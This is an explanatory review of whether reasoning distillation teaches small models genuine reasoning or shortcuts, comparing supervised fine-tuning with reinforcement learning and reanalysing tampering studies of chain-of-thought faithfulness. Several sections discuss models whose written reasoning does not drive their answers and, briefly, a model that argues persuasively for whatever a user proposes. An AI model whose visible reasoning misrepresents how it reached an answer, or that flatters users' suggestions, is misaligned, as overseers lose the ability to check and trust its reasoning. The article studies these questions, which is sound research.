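# Does distillation from large reasoning models teach small models to reason, or only to copy shortcuts?

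## Distillation, reinforcement learning and what "genuine reasoning" could mean

A large reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and such models soon did very well at competition mathematics and programming. They are expensive to run, so developers use them to train smaller ones. In the usual method, reasoning distillation, a large model (the teacher) writes worked solutions to many problems, and developers train a smaller model (the student) to reproduce that text.

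The student's benchmark scores usually rise sharply after distillation, but researchers disagree about what the rise means. The student may have learned a method that still works when the problem changes, or it may have learned shortcuts, relying on features that accompany the right answer in the training data but don't make it right. For example, it might multiply whenever it sees a phrase that happened to appear in training questions where multiplying works, which would fail once someone reworded the question.

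The main alternative to distillation is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the small model attempts problems itself and a program checks its answers. Some researchers think RLVR produces sounder reasoning than distillation. Judging that claim requires knowing what each method rewards.

### Training on a teacher's traces

A teacher model's response consists of its reasoning, called the trace, and a final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-known recipe for training a student model on such responses.

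To collect traces, DeepSeek first sampled several responses to each of a large set of problems from a partly trained version of its R1 model and kept only the correct ones. Fixed rules checked some of the answers, and for others a second model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the response with a reference solution. DeepSeek also dropped traces that mixed languages or were otherwise hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, and roughly 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, brought the total to about 800,000. The rule-based check covers only the final answer (or, for code, whether the program passes its tests), so a trace with a false step in the middle stays in the set if its final answer is correct.

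The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each next token in a fixed set of example texts, a token being a word or a piece of one. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the method, give the loss that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right], \qquad y = [r; a]$$

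Here $x$ is the question and $y$ is the teacher's text, which consists of the trace $r$ followed by the answer $a$. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and everything the teacher wrote before it.

Every token has the same weight in that sum, whether or not it mattered to the answer. DeepSeek's mathematics samples average about 6,100 tokens. In a sample of that length, a three-token final answer contributes three of about 6,100 terms, fewer than a remark like "Hmm, okay, let me break this down".

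Although every token has equal weight in the loss, the student changes most on the tokens it found least likely, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines. Suppose a student gives 90% probability to the correct result of a multiplication, but only 10% to the teacher's habit of starting the next line with "Wait". The multiplication contributes −log 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss. "Wait" contributes −log 0.1, or about 2.3, which is roughly twenty times as much. A token's effect on the student therefore depends on how unlikely the student found it, regardless of its relevance to the answer.

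Yu and colleagues nevertheless hold that long traces force a model to learn the causal structure of a problem and keep it from exploiting surface correlations. The formula does not support so strong a claim, because a student that predicted the teacher's text from surface regularities would get the same loss as one that followed the argument, provided their predictions matched. A weaker and more plausible claim is that, in six thousand tokens of algebra, following the algebra may be the best way to predict what comes next. Whether students do this has to be tested. The same survey lists overfitting and limited generalisation among the weaknesses of plain SFT, and describes dozens of attempts to move away from equal weighting. Some of these train only on tokens that a perturbation test marks as critical. One leaves the trace out of the loss and trains only on the answer tokens.

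Training on reasoning traces can raise a student's scores more than training on short responses. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had one teacher respond to the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and then off, and trained matching students on each set of responses. On open-ended mathematics, 7-billion-parameter students averaged 66.3% after training on traces and 45.0% after training on short responses. The effect could reverse for the smallest students. At half a billion parameters, with a mathematics-only training set, they scored 9.2% after training on traces and 14.5% after training on short responses. The gain at 7 billion parameters has at least two possible explanations. The student may have learned a method from the traces, or it may only benefit from writing more, since students trained on traces wrote 7 to 15 times as much text at test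 time.

### Training on checked answers

RLVR starts with a base model, one that has not yet undergone distillation or reinforcement learning, and gives it no worked solutions. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. It did not otherwise constrain the content of the reasoning.

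The algorithm DeepSeek used, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each attempt against the others at the same question. If the rewards for a question's $G$ attempts have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, an attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets a score, called its advantage, of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. If one of the four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0 (leaving format aside), with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If three were right and one wrong, each right attempt would get about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73, so an attempt with the rarer outcome counts for more. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the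 mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clipping stops a single batch from moving the model too far, and the last term penalises drift from a reference copy.

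Like SFT, GRPO does not single out the important tokens. It assigns one advantage to a whole attempt, so the decisive step and an idle remark in a successful trace get the same credit. Unlike SFT, however, GRPO compares successful attempts with failed ones, and the advantages in a group add up to zero. If "Wait" appears in all four attempts of the example, it gets +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, and the updates roughly cancel. DeepSeek had already removed the failed attempts from its distillation set, so every mannerism of the teacher appears with a right answer, and the loss trains the student to reproduce all of them.

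This is a limited argument for RLVR. A shortcut that works on most training problems will appear more often in correct attempts than in incorrect ones, so GRPO will reinforce it just as it would a sound method. RLVR also depends on the base model sometimes solving a problem, which is one reason researchers look at pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct.

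On-policy distillation combines RLVR and ordinary distillation in that the student writes the text, as in RLVR, but the teacher scores every token, as in ordinary distillation. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the score as the log-ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to the student's. Training therefore discourages tokens that the teacher was less likely than the student to write.

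### How the question arose

In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, on its 800,000 samples. It used only SFT, although it expected that adding reinforcement learning would raise the scores substantially. To test whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, it also ran RLVR for more than 10,000 steps on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for its 32-billion-parameter student. The scores below are percentages correct on a US high-school mathematics competition (AIME 2024), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

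| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Not a reasoning model | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | Distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | Distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
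| Qwen 32B | Distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B | RLVR only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The distilled 32B model beat its RLVR counterpart on every benchmark, by 25.6 points on AIME and by 2.7 on MATH-500, where both scored close to the maximum. DeepSeek concluded that distilling a stronger model into a small one works very well, while small models that rely on large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. It added that going beyond human intelligence might still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

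However, the two 32B models drew on different resources. The student learned from traces produced by applying reinforcement learning to a 671-billion-parameter model, about twenty times the size of the model that was trained with reinforcement learning directly. The result is therefore good evidence that copying a strong reasoner takes fewer resources than becoming one. It provides little evidence about which of the two models reasons better, because the scores count only correct final answers.

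The tests also resemble the training data. About half of the 800,000 samples were mathematics and a quarter were code. The 1.5B student beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on AIME but lost to it by about 16 points on both science and programming, which would be odd if the student had learned to reason generally. Part of the explanation is that DeepSeek built the 1.5B and 7B students on base models already specialised in mathematics. DeepSeek removed training text that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions, but acknowledged that variants of those questions might remain online. It therefore tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which postdated its training, and R1 solved 75%. DeepSeek reported the six students' AIME results only for the 2024 exam.

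Plain distillation on traces is still in use. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT on teacher responses as widely adopted, and its refined version of the method produced a 4-billion-parameter model that outperforms some models with 32 billion. But developers in 2026 often combine several methods. Some follow distillation with RLVR, while others use on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team in which on-policy distillation did better than RLVR with about a tenth of the GPU hours.

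*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes how Meta combined distillation and reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model. Meta first fine-tuned the model on data that included traces from its much larger Muse Spark, then applied on-policy distillation from the same teacher, then reinforcement learning. It found that this worked better than reinforcement learning alone for a model of that size, and that the on-policy stage made the later reinforcement learning more effective. The final model scores 94.7% on AIME 2026. For the first 95% of pre-training, Meta had also trained the base model to match Muse Spark's next-token probabilities, which is itself a form of distillation. The distinction between "distilled" and "RL-trained" is therefore clearer in experiments than in the models people now download.

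### Three meanings of "causal reasoning"

Critics of distillation often say that student models learn correlations instead of causes. "Causal" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a model can satisfy any one of them while failing the other two.

In one usage, a model's reasoning is genuine if the trace it writes causes its answer. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether distilled and RLVR-trained models differ in this respect. It calls the ideal arrangement a causal chain, in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. The worrying alternative is a common cause, in which the question produces the answer directly and the trace is an explanation added alongside. Researchers test for this by altering the trace and measuring how much the answer changes, which is the model's trace dependence.

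A model can also be said to reason causally if its output depends on the features of a problem that determine its answer, such as the quantities and the relation between them, and not on irrelevant ones, such as the names, the wording or a stray number. We can test this by changing the problem and checking whether the output changes.

Benchmarks such as CLadder and Corr2Cause test knowledge about causation, such as whether a drug worked or what would have happened otherwise. Fu and colleagues explicitly distinguish these benchmarks from their own work, where the variables are parts of a response rather than things in the world. Their statement that RLVR reduces "spurious correlations" can still mislead, because it seems to be about the features of problems, while their main interventions replace the reasoning or plant a wrong answer in the prompt.

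An invented example shows how the three differ. The answer to "Six boxes hold 4 pens each. How many pens are there?" is 24. If the question is reworded as "24 pens fill 6 boxes, with the same number in each. How many pens are in each box?", the answer is 4. The example compares three hypothetical students.

Student A multiplies whenever the word "each" appears. It writes out the multiplication and copies its answer from the last line, so if an experimenter changes that line to 30, it answers 30. Student B works out the relation between boxes and pens correctly, but does so internally before writing anything, and its answer stays the same whatever the trace contains. Student C also multiplies at the word "each", but like B it ignores its trace. It was also trained on a lot of text about statistics. When told that umbrella sales and rainfall rise together and asked whether banning umbrellas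 would stop the rain, it correctly answers no, while A and B answer yes.

| | First wording (correct: 24) | Second wording (correct: 4) | First wording, trace altered to 30 | Umbrella question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 24 | 144 | 30 | Wrong |
| Student B | 24 | 4 | 24 | Wrong |
| Student C | 24 | 144 | 24 | Right |

An ordinary benchmark covers only the first column, where all three models get full marks. A study that tampers with traces would conclude that only A really reasons, while one that rewords problems would conclude that only B does. The two studies could therefore disagree about A and B even if both were done correctly.

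Reliance on the determining features is probably the closest of the three to what people mean by genuine reasoning, because it is the one that predicts whether a model will get a changed problem right. Trace dependence matters because people can check a model's answer by reading its reasoning only if the two are connected. But low trace dependence on an easy problem is weak evidence of a shortcut. A model that can multiply 6 by 4 without writing anything down doesn't need its trace, and one that still answers 24 after someone has inserted 30 into its trace may have corrected the error.

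### Two origins of a shortcut

A student model that relies on a shortcut may have learned it from the teacher, or may have developed it while being trained to imitate a teacher that doesn't use it.

Student A could have come about either way. Perhaps its teacher also multiplied whenever it saw the word "each". That gives the right answer on most training problems, so the traces passed the filter and the student learned the habit from them. Or perhaps the teacher understood every problem, but multiplication happened to be correct in 95 out of 100 training questions containing "each". The student could then predict nearly all of the teacher's text by multiplying whenever it saw the word. The training traces might be word for word the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires giving the teacher the reworded question. If the teacher answers 144, the student probably inherited the habit.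 If the teacher answers 4, imitation becomes the leading explanation, although the base model needs the same test, since it may have had the habit before distillation.

Imitation can create shortcuts in several ways. Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (dated 2027), describe a teacher that repairs a program after a software library has changed. The teacher reproduces the failure, replaces the missing function everywhere, finds that this breaks something else, undoes the change, writes a narrower fix and runs all the tests. The record mixes a reusable method (diagnose, verify, undo changes when a test fails) with edits that suit only this program and details that had no bearing on the outcome. A student that trains on the whole record gets no indication of which parts to keep.

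Thinking Machines points to two further problems. A student can learn a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. It also trains only on situations the teacher got into, so if it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation it hasn't trained on and tends to go further wrong. The second problem is a failure to recover rather than a shortcut, but the two look much the same in a score.

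Developers already filter for some of this. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that Meta discarded traces that revealed the teacher's identity. In its synthetic training data, Meta also switched off training on steps it judged undesirable, such as bad tool calls, even when the overall attempt succeeded. Such filters catch only what developers have thought to look for, and would not have flagged a correct multiplication in a question about boxes of pens.

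The origin of a shortcut also affects which remedy could work. On-policy distillation should help if imitation created the shortcut. When the student writes 24 × 6 for the reworded question, a teacher that handles the problem correctly gives the multiplication sign a low probability, and the student is penalized on that token. A teacher with the same shortcut would give the sign a high probability, so the penalty would not correct the student. Thinking Machines call this kind of reward "unhackable" because a student can score well only by producing what the teacher rates as likely, but that doesn't help when the shortcut came from the teacher. RLVR doesn't rely on a teacher and can remove a shortcut of either origin, but only if the training problems include enough cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

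## Replacing the reasoning and biasing the question: causal graphs of distilled and RL-trained models

Fu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model's answers follow from its reasoning, and that distillation does not. To test this, they altered the reasoning a model had written, or added a wrong suggestion to the question, and checked whether the answer changed. Two models trained with reinforcement learning each showed what the paper considers the ideal pattern on five of six tasks, while three distilled models each showed it on three.

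The method comes from an earlier conference paper, *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). That paper applied it to GPT-4 and other models that write out their steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), but have no separate thinking stage. Fu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier paper, extended the method to large reasoning models.

### Four variables and how to tamper with them

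A large reasoning model usually writes long, exploratory thinking, with false starts and checks, and then a short, tidy solution for the user before giving its answer. Both belong to the trace, but Fu and colleagues treat them as separate variables, the thinking $T$ and the visible steps $X$. The other two variables are the instruction $Z$ (the question and any directions that come with it) and the answer $Y$. Models without a thinking stage have only $Z$, $X$ and $Y$.

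To find out whether the question, the thinking or the steps affect the answer, the experimenters change one of them, hold the other two fixed and have the model answer again. They put random content into parts of the thinking and the steps. In the original version, Bao and colleagues replaced the numbers in a mathematical solution with random digits, or negated the last third of the statements in a logical argument. To bias the question, the experimenters add a sentence such as "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong.

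The measure is the change in accuracy, or average treatment effect. For the steps it is

$$\text{ATE} = E(Y \mid Z, T, do(X)) - E(Y \mid Z, T)$$

where $do(X)$ means that the experimenter set the steps and the model did not write them. Since all the alterations should do harm, Fu and colleagues count any rise in accuracy as zero. They then divide the fall by the largest fall possible, which in their tables is the accuracy before the alteration:

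$$\text{R-ATE} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

The relative effect is 100% whether a model's accuracy drops from 90% to zero or from 70% to zero. An effect of 100% is hard to reach on multiple-choice tasks, because a model that can no longer work out the answer will still guess right a quarter or a third of the time.

McNemar's test then decides whether the effect is large enough to count. It compares each question with itself before and after the alteration and ignores those where the result stayed the same. Suppose $b$ questions went from right to wrong and $c$ went from wrong to right. If the alteration made no difference, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal, so the test looks at how lopsided they are:

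$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

When the probability of so lopsided a split is below 0.01, Fu and colleagues draw an arrow from the altered variable to the answer.

DeepSeek-R1 normally gets 99.0% of 500 three-digit multiplications right. With random content in its steps it gets 65.2%, a relative effect of (0.990 − 0.652)/0.990, or 34.1%. With random content in its thinking it gets 98.8%, and with a wrong suggestion in the question 98.2%, so those effects are 0.2% and 0.8%. The net loss of right answers is 169 with the altered steps, one with the altered thinking and four with the suggestion. Even if the suggestion changed only four answers, all from right to wrong, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about one time in eight. Of the three, only the steps therefore get an arrow to the answer in the causal graph.

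Each combination of model and task is one of four types, depending on its arrows. For large reasoning models, an arrow from either the thinking or the steps counts as an effect of the reasoning.

| Graph type | Does altered reasoning change the answer? | Does a wrong suggestion change it? | Fu and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons its way to the answer |
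| II, common cause | No | Yes | The steps explain an answer reached some other way |
| III, full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of the two |
| IV, isolation | No | No | The model recalls a memorised answer |

R1's multiplication is type I, the ideal. Random thinking had only a tiny effect on the answer, but R1's original thinking may well have shaped the answer by producing the visible steps. Suppose R1 works out in its thinking that 312 × 204 is 63,648, then restates the solution in its visible steps: 312 × 200 = 62,400, 312 × 4 = 1,248, total 63,648. Scrambling the thinking at that point does no damage, because the steps still contain everything needed for the answer. An experiment that holds the steps fixed can therefore detect only what the thinking contributes beyond them. For R1, that contribution wasn't significant on any of the six tasks, whereas for QwQ-32B, a smaller model trained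 with reinforcement learning, the thinking had a separate effect on four.

The test with a wrong suggestion has a similar limitation. The experiment adds the suggestion to the question after the model has written its reasoning and leaves that reasoning unchanged, so it measures whether a suggestion can override a finished solution. In ordinary use, the suggestion would be there from the start and could influence the reasoning. A model that wrote persuasive arguments for whatever the user proposed could still pass this test.

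### Results on six tasks

The tasks were nine-digit addition, three-digit multiplication, MATH-500, two sets of multiple-choice deduction problems (ProofWriter and FOLIO) and LogiQA, which tests logical reading comprehension. Three of the models share the base model Qwen2.5-32B: the distilled 32B model, QwQ-32B, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had ordinary instruction tuning without long reasoning traces.

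| Model | Main training | Addition | Multiplication | MATH-500 | ProofWriter | FOLIO | LogiQA | Ideal graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | III | I | III | I | I | III | 3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | I | I | III | III | I | III | 3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | III | I | I | III | I | II | 3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | I | III | I | III | I | III | 3 |
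| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | I | I | I | I | I | IV | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mixed | III | I | I | I | I | I | 5 |

The distilled 32B model averaged 84% accuracy, against 76% for the instruction-tuned one, but had the same number of ideal graphs. Fu and colleagues conclude that distillation improves performance but not causality, and that RLVR improves causality.

However, in an ideal graph the answer depends on the reasoning and not on a wrong suggestion in the question, and the distilled models fell short only on the second requirement. Altering the reasoning changed their answers in 17 out of 18 cases, about as often as for QwQ and R1 (11 out of 12). The wrong suggestion significantly affected the distilled models in 9 out of 18 cases, compared with 1 out of 12 for QwQ and R1. The graphs therefore support the claim that a wrong suggestion sways the distilled models somewhat more easily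 once their reasoning is complete.

The effects are small. At 32 billion parameters, a wrong suggestion made the distilled model lose an average of 2.5% of its correct answers, compared with 5.3% for the instruction-tuned model and 0.7% for R1. The distilled model was therefore about half as suggestible as the instruction-tuned one, which the count of ideal graphs doesn't show. On addition, the effect was 19.7% for the instruction-tuned model and 2.2% for the distilled one. But on multiplication, where the instruction-tuned model had no effect, the distilled model had one of 2.3%, which was enough to keep its graph from being ideal.

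Altering the steps has much larger effects, and these don't favour reinforcement learning either. It made R1 lose about 26% of its correct answers, averaged over the six tasks. On MATH-500, R1 lost 10.8% and the distilled 32B model lost 97.1%. Fu and colleagues report an average loss of 53.3% for the distilled model, slightly below the instruction-tuned model's 55.9%, and describe the change as minimal. But the six figures they print for the distilled model average 68.4%. If those figures are right, distillation noticeably strengthened the link between steps and answer. On either average, the distilled model depended on its steps at least twice as much as R1 did.

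### When ignoring the steps is the better response

Whether that counts in the distilled model's favour is another matter, because a careful reasoner should sometimes notice the mistakes in altered steps.

Two older models show the problem. Bao and colleagues scrambled the numbers in solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 1.8%, while GPT-4's fell only from 94.8% to 93.2%. By the rules in Fu and colleagues' paper, GPT-3.5 has the ideal graph on this task and GPT-4 has type IV, which they associate with memorised answers. It seems likelier that GPT-4 detected the wrong numbers and solved the problem again. GPT-4 could use the steps, since its accuracy rose to 100% when Bao and colleagues supplied correct ones, and their 2024 paper gave it the ideal graph for that reason. Fu and colleagues kept only the harmful alterations, which removes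 the arrow from GPT-4's steps to its answer.

The result also depends on how the steps are altered. Bao and colleagues tried several methods. Negating statements at the beginning or in the middle of an argument made little difference, so they negated the end. Swapping names or reordering the steps usually made the model start a new line of reasoning, so they dropped those methods for one that kept the model relying on the text it was given. This is a sensible way to test whether the steps can influence the answer. But because they searched for an alteration that had an effect, an arrow from steps to answer partly reflects that search. A model that merely copied its answer from the last line, like Student A in the earlier example, would also get the arrow every time.

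Reasoning models tend to recover when their reasoning is corrupted, as long as they can keep reasoning afterward. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text into the thinking of nine models, including four of DeepSeek's distilled models and QwQ-32B, then let the models continue. On problems they could already solve, the models nearly always got back to the right answer, and larger models did so more reliably. Fu and colleagues' models could not recover this way because the experiment fixed everything up to the answer.

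The same paper also measured how well models find the first mistake in somebody else's reasoning. The RL-trained QwQ-32B did better than the distilled 32B model from the same base on all five tasks. It scored 66.9% to the distilled model's 31.4% on logical deduction, though the gap on arithmetic was small (90.3% to 89.4%). This difference is a problem for the graph method, because a model that is better at spotting errors should change its answer less when someone plants errors in its steps.

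Still, the graphs are somewhat informative. Bao and colleagues checked how often a model's steps and answer disagreed, with wrong steps leading to a right answer or the reverse. On addition, where both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had type II graphs, this happened 65% and 74% of the time. In the four cases with ideal graphs, the rate was between zero and 18%. The order isn't perfect, since GPT-4 had a type III graph on ProofWriter and a rate of only 6%. But the tampering experiments did identify addition as the task where the written steps had least to do with the answer, and GPT-4 could do nine-digit sums almost perfectly without writing any steps.

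### How much depends on the threshold

R1 fell short on only one task, addition, where a wrong suggestion lowered its accuracy from 99.6% to 97.8%. That drop is nine questions out of 500, a relative effect of 1.8%, yet it counts as an arrow in the causal graph. Mistral-7B, a base model that Fu and colleagues also tested, dropped from 42.2% to 31.9% on FOLIO when the question contained a wrong suggestion, but this relative effect of 24.4% does not count as an arrow.

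Part of the explanation is that FOLIO has only 204 questions. Mistral lost a net 21 right answers, and a fall of that size could fail McNemar's test if enough other answers changed from wrong to right. But Bao and colleagues report the same fall and mark it as significant at the same threshold. One of the two papers must be wrong, and the graph is type II in one and type IV in the other.

Small test sets also make the ideal graph easier to get. A model qualifies partly by showing no significant response to a suggestion, and significance is harder to reach with fewer questions. In the exact version of McNemar's test, at least eight answers have to change in the same direction before the result can be significant at 0.01. Eight answers are 1.6% of a 500-question set and 3.9% of FOLIO, the smallest set. All six models in the table above have the ideal graph on FOLIO.

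The relative effect is also unreliable when accuracy is low. Mistral-7B solved one of 500 addition problems, and none when given a wrong suggestion, a relative effect of 100%. That single problem counts as much toward the model's average suggestibility of 36.9% as hundreds of logic questions do. Without addition, the average falls to about 24%.

The type of graph a model gets can change with the test and the prompt. Bao and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both classify four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2) on the same six tasks, but they disagree on 7 of the 24 graphs. Llama2-70B has no ideal graphs in the first paper and two in the second. The main reason is that the first paper used more kinds of alteration, including correct steps and reworded instructions. Without any further training, GPT-3.5 had two ideal graphs when its prompt contained no worked examples, three with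 two examples, two with four examples and three with eight.

Against that background, the difference between three ideal graphs and five is small. For any single pair of models, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.55 that chance would produce a difference at least as large. For the pooled results on wrong suggestions, 9 out of 18 against 1 out of 12, that probability is only about 0.02, but the calculation treats the cases as independent even though they reuse the same questions.

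### Before and after GRPO

Comparing finished models doesn't show what caused the differences between them, so Fu and colleagues also trained a model. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 2,000 steps on mathematical word problems, then tested it on the same six kinds of task, with shorter sums and products to suit its size. The number of ideal graphs rose from one to four, and average accuracy rose from 59% to 62%.

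This is better evidence because it compares the same model before and after RLVR, with no other changes. But again, the improvement came from greater resistance to suggestions. The average effect of altering reasoning steps fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%, so the answers did not become more dependent on the written reasoning. The effect of a wrong suggestion changed as follows.

| Task | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Graph type |
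|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 7.2% | 20.4% | III, unchanged |
| Multiplication | 6.3% | 9.0% | III, unchanged |
| MATH-500 | 13.1% | 0% | III to I |
| ProofWriter | 11.2% | 1.5% | III to I |
| FOLIO | 3.8% | 0% | I, unchanged |
| LogiQA | 3.1% | 1.9% | III to I |

The changes on MATH-500 and ProofWriter are large, while the change on LogiQA is about a percentage point and happened to cross the threshold. Fu and colleagues cite the logic tasks as compelling evidence that RLVR teaches causal patterns that transfer, since the training problems were all mathematical. But they also classify plain arithmetic as outside the training set, and there the model's answers became more sensitive to bias in the question, with the effect nearly tripling on addition. A general improvement in reasoning should not increase this sensitivity, and the paper does not explain the increase.

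Fu and colleagues saved versions of the model during training, and did the same for a run that started from the base model Qwen2.5-3B. Averaged over the six tasks, their figures show that the number of ideal graphs only loosely follows the underlying effects.

| Starting model | GRPO steps | Ideal graphs | Average effect of altered steps | Average effect of a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
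| Base | 0 | 0 | 41.2% | 56.0% |
| Base | 600 | 1 | 67.8% | 15.1% |
| Base | 1,000 | 0 | 62.8% | 11.1% |
| Base | 2,000 | 2 | 64.9% | 15.4% |
| Instruct | 0 | 1 | 61.2% | 7.5% |
| Instruct | 200 | 2 | 53.0% | 7.7% |
| Instruct | 1,000 | 3 | 63.1% | 12.8% |
| Instruct | 2,000 | 4 | 58.7% | 5.5% |

The run from the base model was least suggestible at 1,000 steps, when it had no ideal graphs. In the other run, suggestibility rose between 200 and 1,000 steps, while the number of ideal graphs went from two to three. Fu and colleagues describe causal relationships that improve consistently over training, but little in the table fits that description except the number of ideal graphs in the second run.

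The strongest result is in the first two rows. In 600 steps of GRPO, the effect of a wrong suggestion on the base model fell from 56% to 15%, and the effect of altered reasoning steps rose by more than half. Both changes were in the desired direction and far larger than the threshold could explain. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to answer questions at all, because a base model has only learned to continue text and can easily carry on from whatever is in the prompt. For the instruction-tuned version, the effect of a wrong suggestion was only 7.5% before any of Fu and colleagues' GRPO, lower than the base model reached after 2,000 steps.

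That comparison also complicates Fu and colleagues' case against SFT, which includes an experiment on Mistral-7B. The base model had three ideal graphs, a version with supervised instruction tuning had none, and a version further trained on human preferences through direct preference optimisation had one. They infer that SFT introduces spurious links between question and answer. But average suggestibility rose only from 36.9% to 39.4% with instruction tuning, and the tuning taught the model to follow instructions, without using a large reasoning model's traces. The Qwen models show no sign that instruction tuning generally does this kind of damage, so the Mistral result is weak evidence about distillation.

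### Different training histories

Fu and colleagues describe QwQ-32B as relying almost entirely on RLVR, but its developer, Alibaba, states that the training also used a general reward model, which scores responses without a fixed check of correctness. According to a passage from the Qwen team's announcement, quoted in a reply to a Hugging Face post by the user onekq, reinforcement learning began from a "cold-start checkpoint". In DeepSeek's work, a cold start means a first round of fine-tuning on long reasoning examples. If the Qwen team used the term in the same way, QwQ also had SFT on traces, and the contrast with the distilled 32B model is in how much each relied on SFT.

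DeepSeek-R1 represents RLVR even less well. It combines both kinds of training, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, and is far larger than any student in the comparison. They also tested the May 2025 version, while the students were distilled from one that DeepSeek had finished by January. We therefore can't tell from R1's five ideal graphs whether the students lost something their teacher had. But size alone probably doesn't explain the students' lower count, since the 7B, 8B and 32B students all had three.

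A fair test would distil one copy of a base model, train another with RLVR on the same problems, and compare their causal graphs. Fu and colleagues trained such a pair from Qwen2.5-3B but published no graphs for the distilled copy. They compared the two only on problems with irrelevant facts added, where the distilled copy lost more accuracy.

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, an earlier paper by Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), comes closer to a like-for-like comparison of how the models use their reasoning. They tested the distilled 32B model, QwQ-32B and Skywork-OR1, which is the distilled model further trained with RLVR. They inserted a false restatement of a multiple-choice question's options into the thinking, for example by moving each option to the next letter, and let the model continue. A model passed if it explicitly corrected the mistake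 and kept its conclusion, or accepted the mistake and changed its conclusion to match. It failed if its conclusion didn't fit what it had just written. This scoring avoids the problem with GPT-4 and the word problems, because a model can pass by noticing the error.

| Model | Training | GPQA Diamond | MMLU (global facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 45.5% | 57.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 55.0% | 64.8% |
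| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 57.8% | 68.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 58.1% | 65.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | Distillation, then RLVR | 55.9% | 68.2% |

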